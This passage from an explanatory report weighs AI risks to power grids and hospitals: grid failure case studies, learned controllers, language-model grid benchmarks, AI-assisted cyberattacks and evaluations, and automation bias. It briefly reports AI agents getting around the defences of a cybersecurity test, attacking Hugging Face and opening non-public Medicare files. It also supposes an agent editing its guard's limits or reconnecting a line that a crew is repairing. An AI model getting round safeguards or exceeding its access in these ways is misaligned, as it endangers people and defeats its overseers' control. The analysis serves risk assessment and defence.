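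At 2:32 p.m. a neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy about a major line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for the disconnection. Its operators relied on their outdated information and discounted what other people told them.

The main alarm server failed at 2:41 p.m., and the backup that took over failed 13 minutes later. The company's IT staff knew about the crashes, but for more than an hour nobody in the control room understood that the computers were not working properly. At 3:05 p.m. another major line failed and the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, but the operators did not know that either. The cascade began about an hour later.

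The regional coordinator, MISO, might have warned them, but its state estimator had stopped giving usable results at 12:15 p.m. This program combines measurements with a model of the network to work out voltages and flows, and the model showed a line as in service when it was not. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on before going to lunch. When a second line caused the same problem, an operator mistakenly said it was in service, and an engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to solve the model on that assumption. MISO's tools were fully working again at 4:04 p.m., two minutes before the cascade.

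The estimate from MISO's state estimator had to agree with the physics of the network, so a wrong input produced a visible mismatch. A neural network normally returns an answer for any input, and it could have produced a plausible but false picture of the grid. A utility that replaced a state estimator with a learned model would need a separate check of the model's answers against measured flows.

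A failure in AI that filters alarms could also be harder to detect than the 2003 failure of FirstEnergy's software. A test signal every few minutes would have revealed that failure. It would be much less likely to expose a model that handles the test and most minor alarms correctly but ranks a critical alarm too low for anyone to see.

The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the fault lay in a program with four million lines of code. Finding it was hard, but programmers can correct a faulty line once they have found it. A neural network has no such line to correct, so its developers would have to retrain the model and then test it again, in case the new version could no longer do something that the old one did well.

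### Solar farms that misread the frequency

In California in 2016, many small systems made the same mistake within a fraction of a second, unlike in FirstEnergy's control room, where one system failed and people did not notice. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) describes how the Blue Cut wildfire caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line at 11:45 a.m. on August 16. Protective equipment cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds, as it should. The fault did not disconnect any solar farm from the grid, but solar output fell by 1,178 megawatts.

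The cause was in the inverters, the electronics that turn the direct current from solar panels into alternating current. About 700 megawatts disconnected because inverters calculated that the grid's frequency had fallen below 57 hertz, although it never went below 59.867. The short circuit had distorted the voltage wave, and these inverters measured frequency almost instantly, so they registered the distortion as a large drop in frequency. When manufacturers replayed recordings of the fault, one inverter model gave a reading close to 57 hertz. Another 450 megawatts or so paused because the voltage was low, and about 100 tripped for reasons the manufacturers had not yet established.

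A basic physics check would have shown that the frequency reading was wrong. The standard formula for how fast frequency falls shows that a grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds would take about 0.8 seconds to drop from 60 hertz to 57 if it suddenly ran 50% short of power, but the inverters disconnected after a hundredth of a second.

The inverters' settings came from a misunderstanding. NERC's standard listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 hertz or less in the western grid, and manufacturers took this as an order to disconnect at once. NERC recommended clarifying that inverters could do so if the equipment needed protection, but did not have to. The manufacturer agreed to have its inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency.

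That fix was easy, but it did not end the wider problem. The grid operators found eleven disturbances of this kind between August 2016 and May 2017. In spring and summer 2021, more than 100 large solar plants in California shed gigawatts of output during faults, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022). NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Report* (2021) describes the first widespread case in Texas, in May 2021, when a disturbance reduced output at solar plants up to 200 miles away.

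Repairs were slow partly because some equipment was old. To stop its inverters pausing at low voltage, one manufacturer would have had to replace or make major changes to about 40% of those in service. Some other inverters came from companies that had gone out of business. A supplier can correct every copy at once only if it still exists and the hardware can run the correction.

Testing one inverter would probably not have revealed the danger, because a single solar farm that disconnects to protect itself does no harm to a large grid. NERC's simulations suggested that one transmission fault could expose about 7,200 megawatts of solar capacity in California to low voltage, and that the inverters had to restore their output within five seconds to leave a safe margin. An AI controller used in thousands of batteries would need the same kind of test, with all of them responding to one disturbance.

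Engineers would also find it harder to predict what the AI controller would do. The 57-hertz limit and the hundredth of a second were written settings that engineers could look up and change. A learned controller may have no single setting that makes it disconnect, so engineers would have to test it on recordings of many faults.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers, like generators, can upset a grid's balance. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how, one evening in July 2024, data centres in Virginia stopped drawing about 1,500 megawatts. The incident began when a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit.

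Many faults on power lines are brief, so automatic equipment disconnects the line and then reconnects it. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage. There were six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

Many of the data centres had automatic controls that count voltage dips and, typically after three in a minute, move the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. NERC staff call this "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025). About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

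Both automatic systems did what their owners wanted. The utility's system was meant to restore a line quickly, and the data centres' system was meant to protect their computers from an unreliable supply. Power Magazine points out that the counting scheme did not account for how utilities normally reconnect lines. Nobody had designed the combination, and grid operators did not expect it.

The effects in 2024 were mild. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, and operators switched off some equipment to bring the voltage down. But on July 22, 2026, data centres in the same area stopped drawing about 3,800 megawatts from the grid, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. That was nearly 4% of the power its customers were using. The first group to disconnect had been drawing 2,970 megawatts, and its loss raised the voltage enough to make a second group disconnect. PJM brought supply and demand back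 within its limits in nine minutes.

The two groups in 2026 show how a shared sensitivity can turn one disturbance into a series. AI controllers belonging to different companies could do the same if each learned to treat the others' reactions as a new emergency. Testing a single controller on a simulated grid where everyone else behaves as usual would not reveal this.

In software, trying again is usually an easy way to deal with an error, and AI agents do it often. Retries can be riskier on a grid, where each attempt is a physical event that other equipment responds to. A designer could limit how often an agent may repeat a switching action, but choosing a sensible limit requires knowing what customers' equipment does after the second or third attempt.

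### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the conclusions of a panel of 49 experts in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The panel found that the central problem was excess voltage. It lists many interacting causes, and AI is not among them.

Voltage on a transmission grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields instead of doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power pushes the voltage up, and equipment that absorbs it brings the voltage down. The timeline below combines ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*:

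| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power oscillated across the grid in two episodes, and the operators' remedies left voltages higher |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages began to rise as about 500 MW of large renewable generation reduced output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnected in several regions |
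| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last power link to France failed |

Many of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated, regardless of the voltage. When one reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, so the voltage rose and the next plant was more likely to disconnect. There was also very little safety margin, because Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines where the usual European limit is 420, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440. Some disconnected at lower voltages because their protection settings did not follow the rules.

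Spain and Portugal had well-tested automatic defence plans, which worked as designed but did not help because the emergency was excess voltage. The plans' designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, in which the frequency falls and the grid can recover by disconnecting customers. Disconnecting customers does not cure excess voltage and can make it worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage.

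An AI controller trained on European grid records could have had a similar weakness. The panel describes the blackout as the first of its kind, so the records would have contained no earlier example. But Power Magazine reports that the blackout's root causes were remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, so the training data might still have included some evidence of the danger.

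Simulated blackouts could fill the gap only if the simulator matched the real grid. A simulator built from the official rules would have shown generators staying connected at voltages where some actually disconnected. It would also have had little information about rooftop solar, which neither national nor local operators could monitor properly. A controller can perform perfectly in such a simulator while learning to rely on generators that would disconnect from the real grid.

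The blackout is also evidence for more automation. Spain's operators switched shunt reactors, large devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. Only about 58% of this capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because staff had switched some off during the earlier oscillations, and they had no time to connect the rest. pv magazine reports that operators also could not see in real time how far the generators' reactive power fell short of what the grid required.

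The panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically. A simple rule can do this without AI, by connecting a reactor when the voltage stays above a limit. A learned controller might be better at choosing among hundreds of devices, but it should be compared with a good fixed rule, not with an operator who has less than a minute to act.

### Forecasts in unfamiliar weather

Forecasting is the most established use of AI on the grid, and its errors can be hard to see in the usual statistics. Suppose a model's demand forecast is wrong by 2% on 364 days of the year and by 12% on the hottest day. Its average error is 2.03%, which barely reflects the hottest day. On a grid with 50,000 megawatts of demand, 12% is 6,000 megawatts, and an operator who has scheduled too few power stations may have to disconnect customers.

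Some demand-forecasting models fail predictably when the weather is outside the range of their training data. A common type sorts past days into groups, such as "weekday, above 38°C", and predicts the average demand in the matching group. A model whose hottest training day reached 40°C would put a 43°C day in the same group as a 40°C day. If each extra degree adds 1,000 megawatts of air conditioning, its forecast would be about 3,000 megawatts too low. Neural networks can continue a trend beyond their data, but they may do so incorrectly.

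Utilities can reduce the danger by measuring a forecasting model's accuracy separately on extreme days and by raising reserves when the next day's forecast weather is outside the range of the training data. The extra reserves add little cost overall because such days are rare. Raising reserves this way works less well for unfamiliar combinations, such as an ordinary temperature on a public holiday with heavy smoke over the solar farms, because each condition would fall within the training range by itself.

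Commercial use is growing. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a partnership between Google and the utility Santee Cooper on AI-driven forecasting. It also lists a New York audit of utilities' AI that found risk in a "growing dependency". People usually have hours to correct a forecast, but they need a second forecast to compare it with.

### Bad readings in an automatic loop

An automatic controller may act on a wrong reading before anyone can check it. The wrong line status in Ohio and the wrong frequency in California were both input errors, but a sensor stuck at a believable value can be harder to catch than either.

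A controller meant to hold a line at 400 kilovolts can push the voltage too high if its sensor is stuck at 395. It supplies reactive power to raise the voltage, and because the reading does not change, it keeps supplying more while the real voltage climbs. A simple program can make the same mistake, but it is harder to predict how far a learned controller would go. An attacker who can falsify readings could cause the same effect on purpose.

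Engineers have good defences against a single bad sensor. They can compare it with neighbouring sensors, check that the readings are consistent with the physics of the network, and limit how much the controller may change before a person or another device confirms the result. These defences are weaker when many readings are wrong for the same reason. At Blue Cut, every inverter of the affected type might have measured the same false collapse in frequency, so comparing their readings would have appeared to confirm the error.

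### Controllers that learn in simulation

Many researchers want AI to do more than adjust the voltage on one line. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score, and adjusts its weights to score higher. *GridAnchor* (2026) notes that researchers study this method for controlling voltage, frequency and energy use, and that safety remains an open challenge. Some have used it to coordinate voltage control in neighbourhoods with a lot of solar power.

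A team at the University at Buffalo and the University of Texas at Dallas developed a model that reroutes electricity around faults in milliseconds. Nealon and Horner (2024) describe it as an early example of a "self-healing" grid and say it needs more research before use on real networks. The contest series "Learning to Run a Power Network" tests learned controllers on simulated grids.

A controller has to run for a very large number of simulated days without a blackout before testers can conclude that it would rarely cause one. A controller that caused no blackouts in 1,000 different simulated days could still cause about one a year. ENTSO-E calls the Iberian blackout the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years. To show with 95% confidence that a controller would cause less than one blackout every 20 years on average, a tester would need about 22,000 simulated days without a blackout.

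A computer can run that many days. The harder part is making them as varied as real ones, including the rare conditions that matter most. Testers would learn almost nothing about a voltage cascade from twenty-two thousand ordinary days. They can create difficult days, but then the failure rate depends on which days they choose and no longer estimates how often the real grid would fail.

The score used to train a controller can also cause trouble. Human operators sometimes have to cut power to one district to save a region. A controller that loses points for every customer without power may learn to postpone a small, deliberate outage like this and accept a greater chance of a large one. A designer can give large blackouts a heavier penalty, but the controller will learn to avoid them only if they occur often enough in training.

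### Language models given grid tasks

Researchers have begun to test language models on grid work. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent data about a grid, a set of tools and a limited number of checks. The agent must find the failures that would be most dangerous, propose permitted remedies and submit a report with evidence. A hidden program then repeats the physical calculations.

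This design catches mistakes that a quiz would miss. Agents differed in how well they found the worst failure, and also in whether they wasted checks by repeating the same case, backed their claims with evidence and submitted their results. An agent that found the dangerous failure but didn't report it would leave control room operators unaware of the problem, as FirstEnergy's failed alarm did.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range, with 41 types of power-engineering task. It warns that the cheaper or open models engineers are likely to try first still make substantial errors. It also reports that failure by every agent was a useful sign of a defect in the task or its marking. It does not claim that the tests measure competence on an industrial scale.

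*FLARE* (2026) tested whether language models could restore power on a simulated feeder when their information was degraded. The models proposed actions, and a separate program, the guard, calculated each action's physical effects before allowing it. The guard blocked every unsafe action. It rejected 15,706 proposals in total, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe, and 8,165 of the rejections involved overheated equipment.

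Calculating a failure rate from these numbers would require the total number of proposals the models made. The guard was essential, and its rejections were rarely mistaken, since at most 564 of them, under 4%, were of safe actions. The models named in the detailed results were small, with 3 to 24 billion weights, so larger models might make fewer dangerous proposals.

*FLARE* also tested the models under new conditions, created after the main benchmark was finalized, that changed the layout of the network, the share of small energy sources and the amount of power customers used. None of these changes consistently affected the quality of the models' decisions. This is mildly encouraging about how the models might handle unfamiliar grids, though *FLARE* cautions that it does not prove they could handle other changes.

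Changes in the software around a model sometimes mattered more. *FLARE* measures regret, or how far a model's choices fall short of the best available. Removing the agent's memory raised average regret by 0.51 for a Qwen model with three billion weights but hardly changed it for the seven-billion-weight version. Showing the models the true state of the grid changed regret by less than 0.05 for every model. Degraded information therefore does not seem to have been their main difficulty in this test, and better sensors alone would not have made them good operators.

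A guard protects well as long as its model of the grid is accurate. In 2003, MISO's model showed a disconnected line as in service. A guard using that model could have approved an action that overloaded the lines still running. The guard and the agent therefore need separate checks on their data, and the guard should block switching when its calculations do not match the measurements.

AI agents that work in teams can also pass errors to each other. *GridAnchor* argues that earlier work on AI control trains agents to act well but does not verify what they tell each other while running. One agent might report that a line is available when it is not, and the next would base its plan on that report, much as MISO's engineer did after a colleague gave him the wrong line status. Checking each message against the grid data would catch some of these errors without anyone judging the agent's reasoning.

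An agent could also go beyond its task. If told to restore power to as many customers as possible, it might reconnect a line that a repair crew is working on, because it had no instructions about the crew. It might also try to get around the guard, as OpenAI's agents did with the defences around their cybersecurity test. No grid incident of this kind is known. The guard offers no protection if the agent can edit the limits the guard enforces, so a utility should keep those limits, and the locks that protect repair crews, on systems the agent cannot change.

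## Whether AI makes attacks on grids and hospitals more dangerous

Hackers have shut down power supplies and disrupted hospitals several times, and the best-known cases did not involve modern AI. Attacks on grids have so far caused short, local outages. Attacks on health services have disrupted care for weeks, and one contributed to a patient's death. AI could help more people carry out such attacks, or help existing attackers do more damage.

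### What attacks have done so far

In December 2015, a Russian military unit hacked into Ukraine's power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Utility staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour, and staff again restored power manually. In both cases the attackers had taken over the computers that operate the breakers, but the breakers still worked.

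Later attacks on energy companies have mostly done less damage. Hackers linked to Iran forced a small British generator to shut down for four days in July 2026, according to LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days*. The government said the wider energy system was never at risk. Pro-Russian hackers tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden in 2025, according to the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. As of March, the US grid had not had a large-scale breach, according to McDonnell's *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026).

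The N-1 rule gives grids some protection, because an attacker who wants a wide blackout has to disable several lines or power stations at once.

Hospitals have no such rule. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts, and Britain's National Audit Office estimated that about 19,000 appointments were cancelled. Researchers at Imperial College London later found no measurable rise in deaths during the week of the attack, but that finding would not reveal the harm to someone whose cancer was diagnosed a month late.

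Two attacks in 2024 disrupted hospitals by hitting their suppliers. Criminals disabled Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims and payments for much of the American health system. In an American Hospital Association survey, 74% of hospitals said the attack had directly affected patient care, for example by delaying authorisation for treatment. In London, an attack on Synnovis, a company that tests blood samples, led two hospital trusts to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's death.

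Many hospitals rely on the same software suppliers, so one fault can affect many of them. This also helps attackers, because a single break-in at a supplier can do what would otherwise take dozens of separate break-ins.

### Skill, time and knowledge of the target

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of cyberattacks, and that AI is removing that limit. The argument is most plausible for ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models one criminal group as about ten people with around a million dollars in resources, seeking about a million dollars from each victim. If AI let each member handle twice as many victims, the group could double its attacks without recruiting anyone.

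Power stations and water plants have had some extra protection because their equipment is unfamiliar to most hackers. Much of it runs on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks says attackers used to need one of these devices, or long study of its manuals, before they could target it. In Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026), Mueller and other specialists say that AI has reduced the time and expertise hackers need to exploit existing weaknesses, but has not fundamentally changed how they get in.

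Attackers are already using this help. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026) reports that five US agencies warned in August 2026 that hackers were using AI to write software for attacking internet-connected Siemens controllers. The agencies called this "an active threat" rather than a theoretical one. The same type of device played a key role in attacks on American water systems that summer. In some towns the hackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin describes the disruption as limited so far.

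An attacker who knows how equipment works may still fail to break into it. In January, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to find the monitoring screens of a Mexican water utility but failed to break into its operational controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

The study in that title comes from Frenos, a cybersecurity company that tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. The models received information about a potential target and had to work out the steps to a given objective. In 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan, the results varied enormously:

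| Models | Share of attempts that produced a workable plan |
|---|---|
| Three best commercial models | 89.5 to 92.9% |
| Three other leading models | 17.9 to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The test behind the 90% figure gave the models information that a real attacker might have to spend months collecting. Yeni Şafak reports that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos says its research does not show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

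Surprisingly, three leading models did worse than an open-weight one. They may have refused more often, in which case the scores partly reflect refusals as well as ability. Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders cannot check. The company also used fairly simple supporting software, and its co-founder Harry Thomas says in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) that better software could have raised the scores.

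Thomas also worries about what happens after a break-in. An AI agent can study a network for weeks without getting tired, and an intruder who works slowly is harder to notice. For a grid attack, this may matter more than the plan, because much of the work is learning how a particular site is wired and protected. The agent could find some of the information it lacks in documents on the utility's network.

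Statistics on attacks do not yet show how much difference AI has made. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks in a year by adversaries who use AI. That count would rise even if the total number of attacks stayed the same, because more hackers now use AI for all sorts of work. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in April 2026 that the number of nationally significant incidents had stayed "fairly steady", at about four a week. Most came directly or indirectly from hostile states, though ransomware remained the most common threat to most organisations.

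### Tests on simulated control systems

AISI has had models attack simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, rather than only plan attacks. One, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. The other, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours.

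In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate network test in three of ten attempts but never completed Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office computers that lead to the industrial equipment, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that the failure is little evidence about whether the model could attack the equipment itself.

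Within weeks, a later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the corporate network in six, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* No model had completed Cooling Tower before. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But even one success shows that the model can do it, and the result changed so quickly that it would be unwise to rely for long on a model's failure in a test.

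Both simulations were much easier to attack than a real utility. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The simulations therefore lacked the defences a well-run company would have, though they are more realistic for a small water plant where nobody watches the network. AISI is now building ranges with active defenders, which should show how much difference defenders make.

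AISI also measures performance on shorter tasks. In February, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks a leading model can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend predicted, though AISI does not know whether progress has permanently sped up.

The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, also found rapid improvement in its tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 attack challenges on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

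RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model saved time and money by taking advantage of what a different model had already done to a system. A hospital that removes an intruder but repairs only some of the damage may therefore be cheaper to attack a second time.

### How big a catastrophic attack on the grid would be

The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* warns that AI that can carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure could be a "superweapon" comparable to nuclear weapons. The most careful study of this possibility for the power grid is *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe for the research nonprofit GovAI. It examines whether an attack causing $100 billion in damage should be the scenario that triggers costly safeguards on AI models.

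Van der Merwe works backwards from the damage to the blackout needed to cause it, which would leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week. He then examines two ways attackers could cause such a blackout. They could physically damage critical equipment, or set off a cascading blackout and keep it going.

The report puts the disruption at about 10,000 times that of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If 200,000 Ukrainians lost power for six hours, that is 50,000 person-days without power. A week-long outage for 100 million people is 700 million person-days, or 14,000 times as many.

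The cost of a hundred billion dollars also looks reasonable, since it comes to about 143 dollars per person per day over 700 million person-days. The security company Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group estimate that an attack on battery sites that cut off 100,000 customers would cost nearly 39 million dollars a day, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. That is about 390 dollars per customer, or 156 to 195 dollars per person if each customer account serves two to two and a half people.

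Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes a scenario from Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge in which 93 million Americans lose power and losses reach up to $1 trillion. If Lloyd's upper figure is closer to the truth, attackers could cause $100 billion of damage with a much smaller blackout than GovAI assumes.

A large part of the difficulty in attacking a grid is keeping the power off. After the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, operators restored power by the next morning. Even if 50 million people had lost power for 16 hours, or about 33 million person-days, the cost at 143 dollars per person-day would have been less than five billion dollars.

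Van der Merwe found no single missing technical skill that prevents attackers from causing a 100-billion-dollar blackout. The main obstacle seems to be operational capacity, since attackers would have to coordinate many different abilities against dozens or even hundreds of targets. This makes the scenario hard to test for, because testing a model on any single technical problem would not show whether it could run the whole campaign.

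He has two further reasons for thinking the scenario is a poor trigger for expensive measures aimed specifically at it. First, if AI enabled people with little skill to carry out such an attack, it would probably already pose more serious risks in other fields, so a different trigger should have been reached earlier. Second, the most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack. Outside an active conflict, they seem to refrain mainly because they fear retaliation or escalation, so it is unclear whether making the attack easier would make it more likely.

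The first reason is convincing only if someone is testing for those other risks. The second is weaker in wartime, when a state may have decided to accept retaliation. AI could then make attacks more dangerous by letting the state disable more sites at once or keep them disabled for longer.

### Why ten billion dollars may be a better threshold

GovAI considers grid attacks that cause $10 billion of damage "qualitatively easier" and thinks they may be a more useful threshold. Assuming the same cost per person, such an attack would leave ten million people without power for a week. That is still about 1,400 times the disruption in Ukraine in 2015, but attackers would need to hit far fewer targets, so AI could probably make the difference between failure and success for more groups.

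Damage on this scale has happened before, though not on a grid. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through Windows computers in 2017, caused more than $10 billion of damage and stopped work at the shipping company Maersk for a week, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*. GovAI has published a companion report, listed in its *Threat Modeling*, on whether AI could help people make worms that destroy data.

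A threshold of 10 billion dollars may still be too high to include the attacks that states would most like the ability to make. In one scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a leading cyber power wants to be able to knock out a large part of the US grid during a future crisis. It wants to cause billions of dollars in losses and shake public confidence, but stay below the level at which the United States would certainly retaliate. About a million customers lose power. At 390 dollars per customer per day, the outage would have to last almost four weeks to cost 10 billion dollars.

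Ordinary crime could add up to a comparable amount of harm without any single disaster. If cybercrime cost 100 billion dollars a year, AI that made criminals 10% more productive would add 10 billion. GovAI (2026) tried to estimate the real annual cost more precisely, since earlier estimates had left it uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and to calculate how much AI would have to help criminals to add one billion or 10 billion dollars of harm. For hospitals, this calculation is probably more relevant than one based on a single disaster, because ransomware groups attack them one at a time.

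### What cheap copies could change

The ease of copying AI matters most for GovAI's finding about operational capacity. A state that wants to attack a hundred substations needs many teams of specialists, who take years to train. If one AI agent could do a team's work, copies of it could do the work of many teams for the price of the computing.

No test has come close to showing this. Mythos Preview succeeded at Cooling Tower 30% of the time, on an undefended network. If copies had the same success rate at a hundred real sites, about 70 would fail, and the failures could alert defenders before the rest were ready. Copies that use similar methods would also leave similar traces, so a utility that found one intruder could tell the others what to look for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up work among hundreds of copies, but they were all trying to get into the same company's systems.

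Copies would be useful much sooner to criminals, who don't need to hit every target. A ransomware group that attacks a hundred hospitals can profit even if only three of the attacks succeed. So AI seems likely to increase the number of attacks on hospitals before it makes a week-long national blackout possible.

### Retaliation and accidents

Fear of retaliation restrains states more than criminals. Paul Nakasone, former head of the US National Security Agency, says in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that Chinese government-linked hackers have got into American infrastructure, but that states know the United States might also respond outside cyberspace. That fear protects the grid better than hospitals, since the gangs that attack hospitals are not worried about war.

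Fear of retaliation deters attacks only if the victim can tell who attacked. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that if AI makes attacks stealthier, attackers will have less reason to fear retaliation, and that uncertainty about who is responsible could itself raise the risk of war. A state might also blame the wrong country.

The experts Axios consulted tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Such escalation could begin with a hacker who only wants to look around. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected messages, so even a failed attack may disrupt a plant, as Sabin notes. Inexperienced people who use AI to explore systems they don't understand may accidentally cause outages.

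The threat of retaliation also doesn't prevent software from entering a system by mistake. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. This breached a health agency's security, but reading files is very different from stopping a hospital's work. WannaCry and the attack on Synnovis harmed patients mainly because staff could not use the systems they needed.

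### AI for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic and a coalition of 12 large technology companies began Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in widely used software. POWER's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls. When a flaw is repaired, every hospital and utility that installs the update gets the fix.

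AI can also help people notice an attack. Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing provider, says its software has cut the time engineers spend analysing security logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. A similar reduction elsewhere would be valuable. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, cites research that in 75% of breaches the victim's logs contained signs of the intrusion that nobody acted on in time. Both companies have products to sell, and neither figure comes from a utility.

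*Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the cost of running AI may favour the attacker. The most capable AI needs a lot of computing power, and a defender has to use it on every system, while an attacker can choose a few. If a thorough check costs $100 per device, a utility with 5,000 devices would pay $500,000 to check them all, while an attacker who examined 50 would pay $5,000.

But many of those 5,000 devices are the same product, so the manufacturer can check the software once for all its customers, which costs far less than having every utility do it separately. Somebody still has to examine on site how each utility has connected and configured its devices.

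Finding flaws is also much easier than repairing them in a plant that cannot stop. Sabin reports that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading a system can interrupt essential services. If AI finds 30 serious flaws a year in a utility's equipment and engineers can safely repair ten, the utility ends the year with 20 known but unrepaired flaws, which an attacker with a similar model may also have found.

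Some of the best protections don't require AI. The attacks that the US agencies warned about in August targeted controllers exposed to the internet, and a utility can disconnect these devices or restrict access to them without waiting for a fix. Frenos recommends stronger separation between networks and tighter limits on remote access, which make it harder for an intruder in the office computers to reach the equipment.

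CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* is optimistic about what AI can do for defence, but says the benefits depend on governments and companies getting the tools to the organisations that need them. Existing programmes are slow compared with the technology. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, expects to have a national AI cyber shield working within five years. The US Department of Energy's Project Armor, which pays for security assessments and upgrades at energy sites, is also a five-year plan, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid*. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double almost 13 times in five years, though AISI warns against treating its trend as a forecast.

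Preparing to recover may be a better use of limited money than trying to stop every intruder, particularly for attacks that destroy equipment. The largest transformers are hard to replace quickly, so spares could shorten a long blackout, whether a hacker, a storm or a faulty controller destroyed the originals. Congress told the Department of Energy to assess options for stockpiling spares, but government auditors found in 2023 that the department had set no actionable objectives or deadlines for this work (Humphreys, 2024, *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid*).

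## Whether people can take over when the AI is wrong or unavailable

People who fear AI worms count on security teams to remove the copies, those who worry about shared faults count on staff to notice bad advice, and those who want faster adoption count on doctors and operators to stay in charge. All of them assume that humans can step in, but humans may not be able to. A radiologist may not notice that a suggestion is wrong. A grid operator may notice a problem but have no time to act on it. When the computers are down, a nurse may not know which medicines a patient is supposed to get.

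### Noticing a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

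| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
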